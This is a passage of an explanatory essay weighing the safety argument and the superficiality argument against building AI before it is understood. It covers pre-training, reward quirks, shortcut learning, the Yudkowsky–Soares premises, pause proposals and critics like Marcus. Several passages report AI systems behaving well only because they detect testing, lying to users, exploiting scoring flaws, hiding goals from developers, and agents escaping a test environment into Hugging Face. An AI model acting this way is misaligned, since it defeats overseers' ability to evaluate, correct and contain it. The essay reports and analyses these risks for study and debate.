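# Should AI systems be built before their safety and reliability are understood?

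## Background: how AI systems are made and what it means to understand them

Large AI models are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows a programmer's instructions. A handful of companies are training increasingly capable models. Critics say they are doing so too early, and raise two concerns that both stem from how models are made. Some fear what a very capable system might do before anyone knows how to make such a system safe. Others find existing systems shallow and unreliable, and object to the jobs people give them.

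### How a model is trained

A model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output. How it does this depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit acts on another. The weights start out random, so at first the output is gibberish.

In pre-training, the first stage, a program feeds the model text from an enormous collection, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then computes an error based on the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, if the text is "the kettle is on the" and the next word is "stove", a model that gave "stove" a probability of 0.2 would have an error of −log 0.2, or about 1.6, by the usual measure. If it had given "stove" 0.9, the error would be about 0.1. An algorithm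 called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. UT Austin's *How models are made*, a set of lecture slides, describes this as blame assignment, repeated for trillions of tokens.

The repetition takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, estimates that training a leading model takes 10^25 to 10^26 operations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, this would take around a billion years. Aguirre opposes building superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks), but his account of training is the standard one. He also explains that training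 produces such versatile models because the text contains the results of many different human tasks, and a model that predicts it well has to become able to do many of them.

Post-training then turns this text-predictor into something useful. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others, and developers use the scores to adjust the weights so that rewarded answers become more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

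The developers choose the data and how the model is scored, but nobody writes down what the model will do. Its behaviour comes from whichever weights scored well, and the developers learn how the model behaves by trying it out.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case in which models picked up a habit nobody had asked for, putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and they traced the habit to the reward used to train that style. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to favour answers that mentioned a creature over answers to the same problem that didn't. The habit also spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting, helped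 by the use of model-written text as training data. By the time OpenAI found the cause, the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, and the company had to add a written instruction to its coding tool to limit mentions of goblins.

Either side of the debate could use this story. OpenAI found the cause by watching the models in use, but it took months, and the clue was a word that anyone can count. An unwanted behavior without such an easily counted sign would have been harder to trace.

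Ordinary software can also surprise people, but in a narrower way. Aguirre notes that a chess program may make a move no human foresaw, but it will keep playing chess. With a general-purpose model, even the range of things it can do is uncertain until people test it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap," in which test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Part of the reason is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave well in a test because it is being tested.

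### Building, internal deployment and release

Building an AI model, deploying it internally and releasing it are three separate decisions, though people often merge them when they speak of AI being "launched" too early. A company builds a model when it trains it, whether or not anyone outside ever uses it. It deploys the model internally when its own staff use it for work, such as writing the company's code. It releases the model when outsiders can use it, through a website, another firm's product or a downloadable file.

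A rule about one of these decisions may not affect the others. If a government banned the release of a model, the company could still run it on its own computers. If a government banned the training of new models, existing ones could stay on the market. The decisions also differ in how easily a company can reverse them. A company can delete an unreleased model or shut down a website, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

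Complaints about unreliability are mostly about deployment, because a model can mislead people only if they use it. Safety fears also extend to development, because a system capable of doing grave harm on its own initiative might do so during testing, before a careful release policy could help. Internal deployment, in which a company uses a system only in-house, falls between testing and public release, and outsiders see the least of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such systems among the things about which the public and policymakers know little.

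An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, instead of only answering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) borrows the usual stages of development, testing and operation from existing standards, but acknowledges that agents do not fit them well and that tests before deployment do not reliably predict what an agent will do once deployed.

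### Safety, reliability and understanding

"Understanding" an AI system before building it can mean at least three things: knowing that it is safe, meaning that it will not cause grave harm; knowing that it is reliable, meaning that it does its task dependably; or knowing how it works inside.

A system can be safe, reliable or well understood without being either of the other two. A lift that sticks between floors twice a week, for reasons no mechanic has found, is safe if its emergency brake always holds, but it is neither reliable nor understood. Another lift may have come on every call for twenty years, though its wiring diagrams are lost and it has no emergency brake. It is reliable, but nobody can explain how it works, and a snapped cable could kill somebody. A mechanic may understand a third lift completely, and therefore know that its brake is worn through and its motor is about to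 fail.

Engineers have long argued over how reliability relates to safety. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, the MIT safety engineer says that her profession wrongly learns to treat the two as the same thing. In systems with a lot of software, accidents increasingly happen because components interact in ways nobody foresaw, even though each one met its specification. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* says that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A reliability specialist who quotes that line in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* accepts that either can occur without the other, but holds, after more than thirty years in the field, that they tend to go together. These positions are compatible, because reliability can be some evidence of safety without being a substitute for it.

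For AI agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow their definition from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields. They look at four things:

- consistency: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions;
- robustness: whether it copes when conditions change, for instance when a user rephrases a request;
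- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right;
- the severity of the harm when it does fail.

They call the last of these "safety", in a much narrower sense than the one above, and leave it out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. None of the four is the same as being good at the task. For example, their measure of consistent outcomes gives an agent a score of (2*p* − 1)² on a task, where *p* is the fraction of its attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, because its user cannot predict whether a given attempt will succeed.

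Understanding how a system works is a third kind of understanding, and the rarest for neural networks. Developers have every weight and can repeat every calculation, but they mostly cannot tell from those numbers why the model gave one answer and not another, or what it will do with an input nobody has tried. Aguirre compares the attempt to looking for thoughts by peering into a brain. How much this matters depends on what other evidence there is. A lift inspector can rely on the record of past journeys because next year's journeys will resemble them, but there is no such record for an AI system more capable than any before it.

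### Earlier forms of both worries

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the worry about the safety of learning machines when they could do little more than play board games. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he rejected the idea that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Checkers programs were already beating the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He wrote that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they make, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. In his example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production. Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, its makers need to be certain that they have given it "the purpose which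 we really desire". He did not ask anyone to stop building such machines, but he called it naive to assume that using new powers faster is always better.

The worry about shallow competence developed in the 1980s in response to expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called them brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually did not detect when a case was outside their limits. The word now more often means sharp failure after a small change that should not matter. His example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and on a par with specialists. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks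 of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

MYCIN consisted of explicit rules that anyone could read, and it could explain its reasoning to the doctor. It was open to inspection in a way that no large neural network is, but it was still brittle. McCarthy thought that a physician would notice the missing treatment for diarrhoea and look elsewhere for it. The program did reasonably well as long as its user had the common sense it lacked.

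Neural networks learn from examples and do not need hand-written rules, but they too have a strange weakness. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network classified correctly and had a computer search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. For every picture they tried, on every network they studied, the search found a change that was hard to see. One network labelled several quite different pictures "ostrich" after these changes. The researchers called the altered images adversarial examples.

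Noise alone did not explain the errors. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly, but it classified none correctly when the digits had small, deliberate changes. Digits altered to fool one small network also fooled a similar one about 20% of the time, while stronger random noise caused it no errors.

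The follow-up *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) said such results suggested that image classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts". It added that much simpler linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth alone is not the cause. Researchers have since worked on attacks and defences for more than a decade, and a recent mathematical paper is still titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Adversarial images show that these networks classify images differently from the way people do. They are weaker evidence about everyday failures, because random changes seldom produce such images and someone has to search for them.

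The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, raised both worries. It called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter said that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It said powerful systems should be developed only once people had good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. It also called for the field to refocus on making existing systems more accurate, robust and interpretable.

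The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked laboratories to pause building AI systems. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not seek a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of signatories at over 30,000. The Decoder reported that they included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. People could sign because they thought the systems were too powerful or because they thought the systems worked too poorly. The laboratories did not pause, and similar demands have followed, including an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence and calls in 2026 to slow down.

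### The two arguments and what divides the parties

The argument from safety is that nobody should build highly capable AI systems until someone knows how to make them safe. The argument from superficiality is that current deep-learning systems are too shallow and unreliable to justify how people use them.

Two replies compete with them. Some people would build in stages, learn from each system and slow down when the evidence calls for it. Others would deploy now and leave the harms to courts, regulators and the other institutions that deal with new technologies. Five questions divide the parties:

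1. When a model fails in a way that no competent person would, does this show that it works only with surface patterns?
2. Do models become more reliable as they become more capable?
3. How unreliable can a system be and still be worth using for a given job?
4. Can anyone learn how to make a highly capable system safe before building one?
5. Would waiting make the danger smaller, or only postpone it or hand the lead to someone less careful?

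## The case for not building until safety is understood

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, make the most extreme version of the safety argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with roughly today's techniques and understanding of AI would kill everyone on Earth. They want governments to prohibit building one by international treaty.

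Many people who would also wait do not share Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. They think the burden of proof is on the company, which should have to show that a dangerous product is safe before going ahead, and that no AI company can do this yet for its most capable systems.

### The argument from extinction

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, broke the book's argument into four premises while trying out a method for judging whether decision-makers understand a system well enough. In plainer words, the premises are:

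1. Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would overpower the people overseeing it, with catastrophic results.
4. Nobody can undo the first such failure.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the chance of catastrophe at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If they give each premise 56%, the chance falls to about 10%.

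In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They argue that accepting this risk would be wholly out of line with how people treat other risks. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI and share much of the book's outlook, but this part of their case holds even if the book is wrong. It does rely on the 10% estimate, which comes from surveys and aggregated opinion rather than a measured failure rate.

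**Reaching superintelligence.** The evidence for the first premise is mostly recent progress. Barrett and colleagues list steady gains in test scores across generations of models as computing power and data grew. Scher and colleagues add that AI may soon automate AI research, which could cut the remaining time to months or a few years. The premise would fail if progress hit a barrier that more computing power could not overcome. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether more computing power and data will keep raising capability all the way to superintelligence.

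Yudkowsky and Soares's argument rests on a premise about current techniques, so it would not apply to AI built in a different way that let its developers prove it safe. Barrett and colleagues point to work by Yoshua Bengio and others on an AI that predicts honestly and has no stake in the outcome.

**Getting the intended goals.** Developers reward behaviour, but different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained program often ran skilfully past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which training had never penalised. Barrett and colleagues count this kind of experiment as evidence for the second premise, but note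 that researchers dispute how far such results apply to language models.

Scher and colleagues cite failures in language models that developers have tried and failed to remove. Users can still get past safety training with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and models still lie to users and exploit flaws in how developers score a task. Scher and colleagues argue that if developers cannot fix these problems, they are unlikely to solve harder ones in time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His statement supports slowing down, but not necessarily stopping.

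Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the idea of instrumental convergence, which is the usual argument that a system with the wrong goals could be dangerous even if those goals were modest. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system has more money and computing power and nobody switches it off. A superintelligence trying to prove theorems would therefore have a reason to take over computers that people need, even if it had no goal of harming them.

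Jailbreaks and lying show that training does not reliably produce the intended goals. The forecast in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires the stronger claim that training will almost certainly produce goals incompatible with human survival. Barrett and colleagues use this stronger claim as the premise in their breakdown of the argument. The existing evidence supports the weaker claim well but the stronger one only in part. To refute even the weaker claim, developers would need a way to specify a system's goals precisely or to check them by examining its internals.

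**Overpowering human control.** Barrett and colleagues split the third premise into two claims, that a misaligned superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over humanity and that it would escape containment. The support they list includes analyses of what a capable AI could do through computer networks, money and human helpers, and evidence that AI systems act faster than institutions can respond. The analyses come from reports outside the peer-reviewed literature.

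Axios reports that AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This makes escape more plausible, but it is very little evidence that an AI could overpower humanity.

This premise would be false if a superintelligent system could be reliably contained, if physical limits restricted what even a very intelligent system could do quickly, or if other AI systems were strong enough to stop it. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive other AI disasters, such as wars or engineered diseases, so their view that superintelligence is especially dangerous depends heavily on this premise. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Michael Vermeer and colleagues, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, on how hard it is to support a claim that extinction is inevitable.

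**No second try.** Part of the fourth premise is almost self-evident, since nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. The claim that there would be no usable warning is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to hide its goals until nobody could stop it. Barrett and colleagues treat this as a simplification that is accurate enough to plan with. Current models already show some awareness of their situation, and a capable system has a reason to hide its goals if its makers would change them on finding out.

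If that is right, good behaviour is no longer much evidence of good goals. This makes the premise hard to test. It is also in tension with the evidence for the second premise, because developers have caught today's models lying and cheating, so at present they do get warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument works only if models become able to hide misbehaviour by the time it becomes lethal. A reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings would defeat the premise, as would good evidence that failures grow gradually and leave time to respond. People who favour building in stages generally expect something like that.

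Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that a treaty is the right response or that governments need one now. Barrett and colleagues list these as two further claims and say the book argues for them "far less fully". The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would also forbid work that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. Their argument about a system that does not exist therefore also applies to next year's models.

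### The burden of proof

The more modest version starts from a rule that other industries already follow. A manufacturer must satisfy a regulator before its new airliner carries passengers. A drug company has to run trials before it sells a drug, and a power company needs a licence to run a reactor. In each case the company has to wait until it can show that its product is safe enough, and the regulator does not have to prove that the product is dangerous.

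Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. The most capable AI systems could do severe harm to people who never agreed to the risk.
2. When a product could do that, its maker should have to show that it is acceptably safe before going ahead.
3. Developers cannot yet show this for the systems they are trying to build.
4. So they should not go ahead until they can.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defends the October 2025 statement against superintelligence as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its own developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". Some developers have said roughly what Russell attributes to them. Scher and colleagues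 quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation. Such estimates may be wrong, but a company that makes one is in a weak position to argue that it need not prove its systems are safe.

Russell also distinguishes making safe AI from making AI safe. To make AI safe, a developer builds a capable system and then tries to remove its dangerous behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. To make safe AI, the developer starts from a design that gives good reason to expect safety, and builds only what that design allows. In Hardin's account, Bengio asks for something similar. He wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through wrong goals or misuse. Passing many tests would not be enough, because tests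 provide little evidence about situations they don't cover.

In a debate that Shapira published, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defended a ban on superintelligence against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. He based his argument on how much harm superintelligence could do. In *Statement*, his colleague Anthony Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to license AI companies and make them guarantee, both before development and before release, that their systems are controllable and safe.

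Requiring proof of safety before development goes further than the rules for aircraft and drugs. Aircraft makers build prototypes for test pilots to fly, and drug companies give experimental drugs to volunteers, to show that the products are safe before the public uses them. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because regulators examine a reactor's design before anyone builds it. Supporters want something similar for highly capable AI because they fear that testing a system could itself cause a disaster. If they are wrong about that, the comparison with aircraft and drugs supports requiring proof before release instead, and companies could keep training models and testing them in-house.

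The two versions need different evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares forecast extinction, so they need evidence about a kind of system that nobody has built, and a good objection to any one of their premises would defeat the forecast. A supporter of the burden-of-proof argument mainly needs evidence about what developers can show today. A developer could answer that argument with a convincing safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), but not by raising doubts about whether extinction is likely, because under this argument uncertainty counts against the developer.

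But the modest version still requires some forecasting. Its supporters have to show that severe harm is plausible, because otherwise the same rule would apply to a new word processor. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators of aircraft and reactors have had decades of experience with earlier designs to help them decide.

### What supporters ask for

The best-known demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Hardin reports that the prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep control of the result, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Even a perfect proof of safety would therefore not be enough without public consent.

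The first signatories included Russell, the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 at the launch, and the AI Safety Newsletter later put the number above 50,000. Agreement on this scale shows that the worry is not confined to one political camp or to MIRI. It is weaker evidence that the worry is correct, since most signatories are not AI researchers.

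The institute released a poll alongside the statement and reported that 64% of US adults agreed with its position. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 2,000 adults answered online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The 64% combines two answers. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% said that developers should do so only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. Only the 34% chose something close to the statement's own position, because the other 30% would keep the ban even if scientists agreed that the technology was safe.

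Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that, on a different question, 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, while 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development.

Most respondents were wary, but the poll does not show settled support for one policy. Before answering, they read a description of superhuman AI which said that critics warn of "extreme risks" and supporters expect enormous benefits. They could also choose more than one approach. "Regulation like software" came third overall and was the most popular option among men and people who work in technology, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for proof of safety in advance. Tegmark's summary, that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, overstates the result because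 it counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, including people who were unsure and people content to leave development to normal business.

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that the moderator said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

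Hendrycks's pause would stop companies from building more capable general models. He would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could also keep selling access to models they already have. During the pause, they could make those models more reliable and secure, close jailbreaks and hidden backdoors, and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This would only partly address the concern that people already rely on faulty AI, because it would bring some repairs but no limit on use. Another panellist, Max Hodak, objected that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

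People who fear superintelligence disagree about whether to stop developing AI. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign by online creators, takes a position between the two and calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

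### Objections and replies

**The book's argument relies too much on analogy.** Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so supporters must reason from game-playing programs, present-day chatbots and general theories about goals. Barrett and colleagues place the argument in their most uncertain category, which covers systems with no predecessors and no mature theory. Nobody can use experience to check either the answer or the reasoning in such cases, and they describe the evidence as "weak and contested chains, but not absent". They also suspect that nobody could dismiss all the significant objections to the book's argument.

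Scher and colleagues reply that they don't need to prove that AI will cause a catastrophe. They offer only some reasons to think alignment is hard enough that success is "far from guaranteed", and regard that as sufficient when everyone could die. Mistakes in the direction of caution are also easier to reverse. A country that joins a treaty too early may delay new medicines or lose its lead, but it can leave the treaty and start building again. It may not be able to undo the harm from building too early.

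This is a good argument that the risk deserves serious precautions, but it does not establish that everyone *will* die or settle which precaution is best. For very uncertain cases, Barrett and colleagues recommend designing decisions to increase understanding, through iterative development or gradual deployment. That sounds more like building in stages than halting. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that iteration works only while failures are survivable, but that reply relies on their fourth premise, which is among the hardest to test.

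**Nobody has agreed what "solved" means.** The statement requires "broad scientific consensus", but does not say how many scientists have to agree or which ones count. Aguirre wants a guarantee, which is a different standard from the confirmation that the poll question was about. Engineers in other fields rarely guarantee anything; they show that a failure is sufficiently unlikely. Without a test, a temporary halt could last forever, because someone can always think of another way for a system to go wrong. Scher and colleagues themselves say it could take decades.

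Supporters can fairly reply that developers don't need an agreed safety standard to know that they haven't met it. If companies cannot stop users from jailbreaking a chatbot, they would fail any sensible safety test for a superintelligence. Consensus may also be a less vague condition than it looks. Barrett and colleagues say that for systems without precedent, the only available check is something like peer review of the argument and of the process that led people to agree. Still, these points are better reasons for starting a halt than guidance on how to end one. Supporters who want a temporary halt should say in advance what evidence would be enough to end it. Developers would then know what evidence to produce, and the public could see if anyone changed the standard later.

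**The same reasoning could have blocked any technology.** Nobody could have proved in 1903 that aviation would be safe. People made aircraft safer largely by flying them, crashing and investigating the crashes. If inventors had needed proof first, they might never have gained the experience the proof required.

Scher and colleagues agree that bans are usually not the best response to dangerous technologies, but consider superintelligence a unique case. Investigators can study the wreckage after an air crash, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody to investigate. The demand also doesn't cover all AI, since the statement's signatories want to prohibit only superintelligence and Hendrycks would exempt AlphaFold.

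This reply works, but it makes the modest argument depend partly on the argument from extinction. A supporter who would let people build and test aircraft, but not superintelligence, has to justify the difference by saying that a failure of superintelligence could be global and irreversible. That justification needs the third and fourth premises of the argument from extinction, though only as serious possibilities, not as predictions. The exemptions are also narrower in practice than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations, at most a tenth of what Aguirre estimates for a leading model. They set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run would be dangerous, so their plan would also stop many models that fall well short of superintelligence.

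## The case that present systems are superficial and unreliable

The argument from superficiality is about systems that people already use, so it needs no forecast about superintelligence. In steps:

1. AI models learn statistical regularities from their training data.
2. A regularity that holds in the training data can fail elsewhere.
3. The world keeps producing cases unlike the training data.
4. So models will fail, and their users won't be able to predict when.
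5. So nobody should trust them where mistakes are costly.

Someone can accept that models are superficial but deny that this makes them unreliable. A chess endgame table is about as superficial as a program can be, since it only looks up moves in a stored list, but it never makes a mistake because the list covers every position it will be given. A superficial language model would also be reliable if its training covered nearly everything its users asked it to do.

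Someone can also accept that models are unreliable and still want to deploy them. Weather forecasts are often wrong, and people plan around them sensibly. Whether to deploy a model depends on how much harm a mistake would do, who would catch it and how good the alternative is.

### Shortcuts and distribution shift

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues published a study of neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of their images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore do well by identifying where an X-ray was taken. Technicians put a small metal marker in the corner of the image, and hospitals use different markers, which helped a network identify the hospital more than 99.9% of the time.

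The researchers measured how often a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gets 0.5, and ranking the images by hospital alone gets 0.86. A network trained on images from both hospitals got 0.93 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.82 at a third hospital, where knowing the source hospital didn't help. The network had evidently learned something about lungs, since 0.82 is well above chance, but 0.93 overstated its ability to detect pneumonia.

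Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave this kind of failure its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a feature that happens to predict the right answer in the training examples but not elsewhere. The move to a third hospital is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because developers usually take the test images from the same source as the training images.

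The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a simpler case in an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*. In 1998 he trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could repeat some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1, so 6 is 110 and 7 is 111. The training examples therefore fit the rule "copy the number" and the rule "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" equally well, but the second rule turns 7 into 6. The program that ran past the coin in CoinRun had also been trained on examples that fit more than one rule.

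The third step of the argument is that such cases keep turning up. In his May 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus calls this the long tail problem, meaning that there is plenty of data about everyday situations and very little about rare ones. His example is a Tesla that drove into a $3 million jet while its owner was summoning it across a mostly empty airport.

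More training data helps only slowly with rare events. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 kinds of rare event on the road, and each happens once in 100 million miles. A car will meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average. If its developers trained it on 10 million miles of driving, each kind has about a 90% chance of being missing from the data, so most of the rare events the car meets will be new to it. To get about ten examples of each kind, they would need a billion miles. A person, by contrast, can work out not to hit a jet in a car park without ever having seen one there. The argument assumes that AI systems mostly can't reason this way, which is an empirical question.

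### What the critics disagree about

Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic, an approach called neurosymbolic AI, rather than abandon them. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that "deep" refers to the number of layers in a network, not to the depth of what it learns, and he compared the technique to a power screwdriver, which doesn't remove the need for hammers and pliers. In his most notorious essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he attacked the hope that larger models would be enough. Researchers had found scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error in predicting text to its size, data and computing power. As Marcus (2025) recalls in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, he objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that the laws were only observations that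 might stop holding.

Marcus (2026) makes a more limited claim in his latest writing, *The great Generative AI unraveling*. He accepts that one can argue reliability is improving, but says it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing. This is partly a claim about money, and whether a system earns back its investment is a separate question from whether it is dependable enough for a hospital.

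Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, mocked Marcus's 2022 essay when it came out. By January 2026 he was warning in the New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end" (NYU, 2026). He objects to language models in particular. He would keep neural networks but build them to learn how the physical world behaves.

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that a language model's errors build up over a long answer. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each token and can never recover, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of being right. The formula is a poor guide to current models because they often notice a wrong step and go back, and because an answer can be worded in many acceptable ways. It fits better when an agent cannot undo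 a mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns which messages usually follow which, and eventually it can impersonate one of the people. But when the other person is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has never come across a bear or a stick. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", because the models stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning.

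If Bender is right, training on more text would not produce understanding, and a correct answer is not evidence of it. But this also makes her view a weak guide to when models will fail. Current models can answer the question about the bear, because many people have written about bears and sticks. Many models now also learn from images and from whether the code they write works, so they are no longer trained on form alone.

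In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues focus on whether AI products work rather than whether they are understood. They object that policymakers and ethicists debate whether the products are fair or well aligned with human values while assuming that they work, when often they don't. Some attempt an impossible task, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others have design faults, break down in conditions their makers didn't expect, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. Raji and colleagues want regulators to check first whether a product does its job, and to use existing consumer protection and product liability law.

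Their version is the easiest to act on because it starts at step 4. A regulator who finds that a product fails at its advertised job doesn't need to explain why. But their version supports action only against products that someone has shown to fail, and it has few implications for AI in general. Marcus, LeCun and Bender make claims about a whole technology, so its progress could more easily undermine them.

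### How Marcus's predictions have fared

Unlike most critics, Marcus has made many dated predictions that can be checked. These are some of the more informative ones.

| Prediction | Made | Position in December 2026 |
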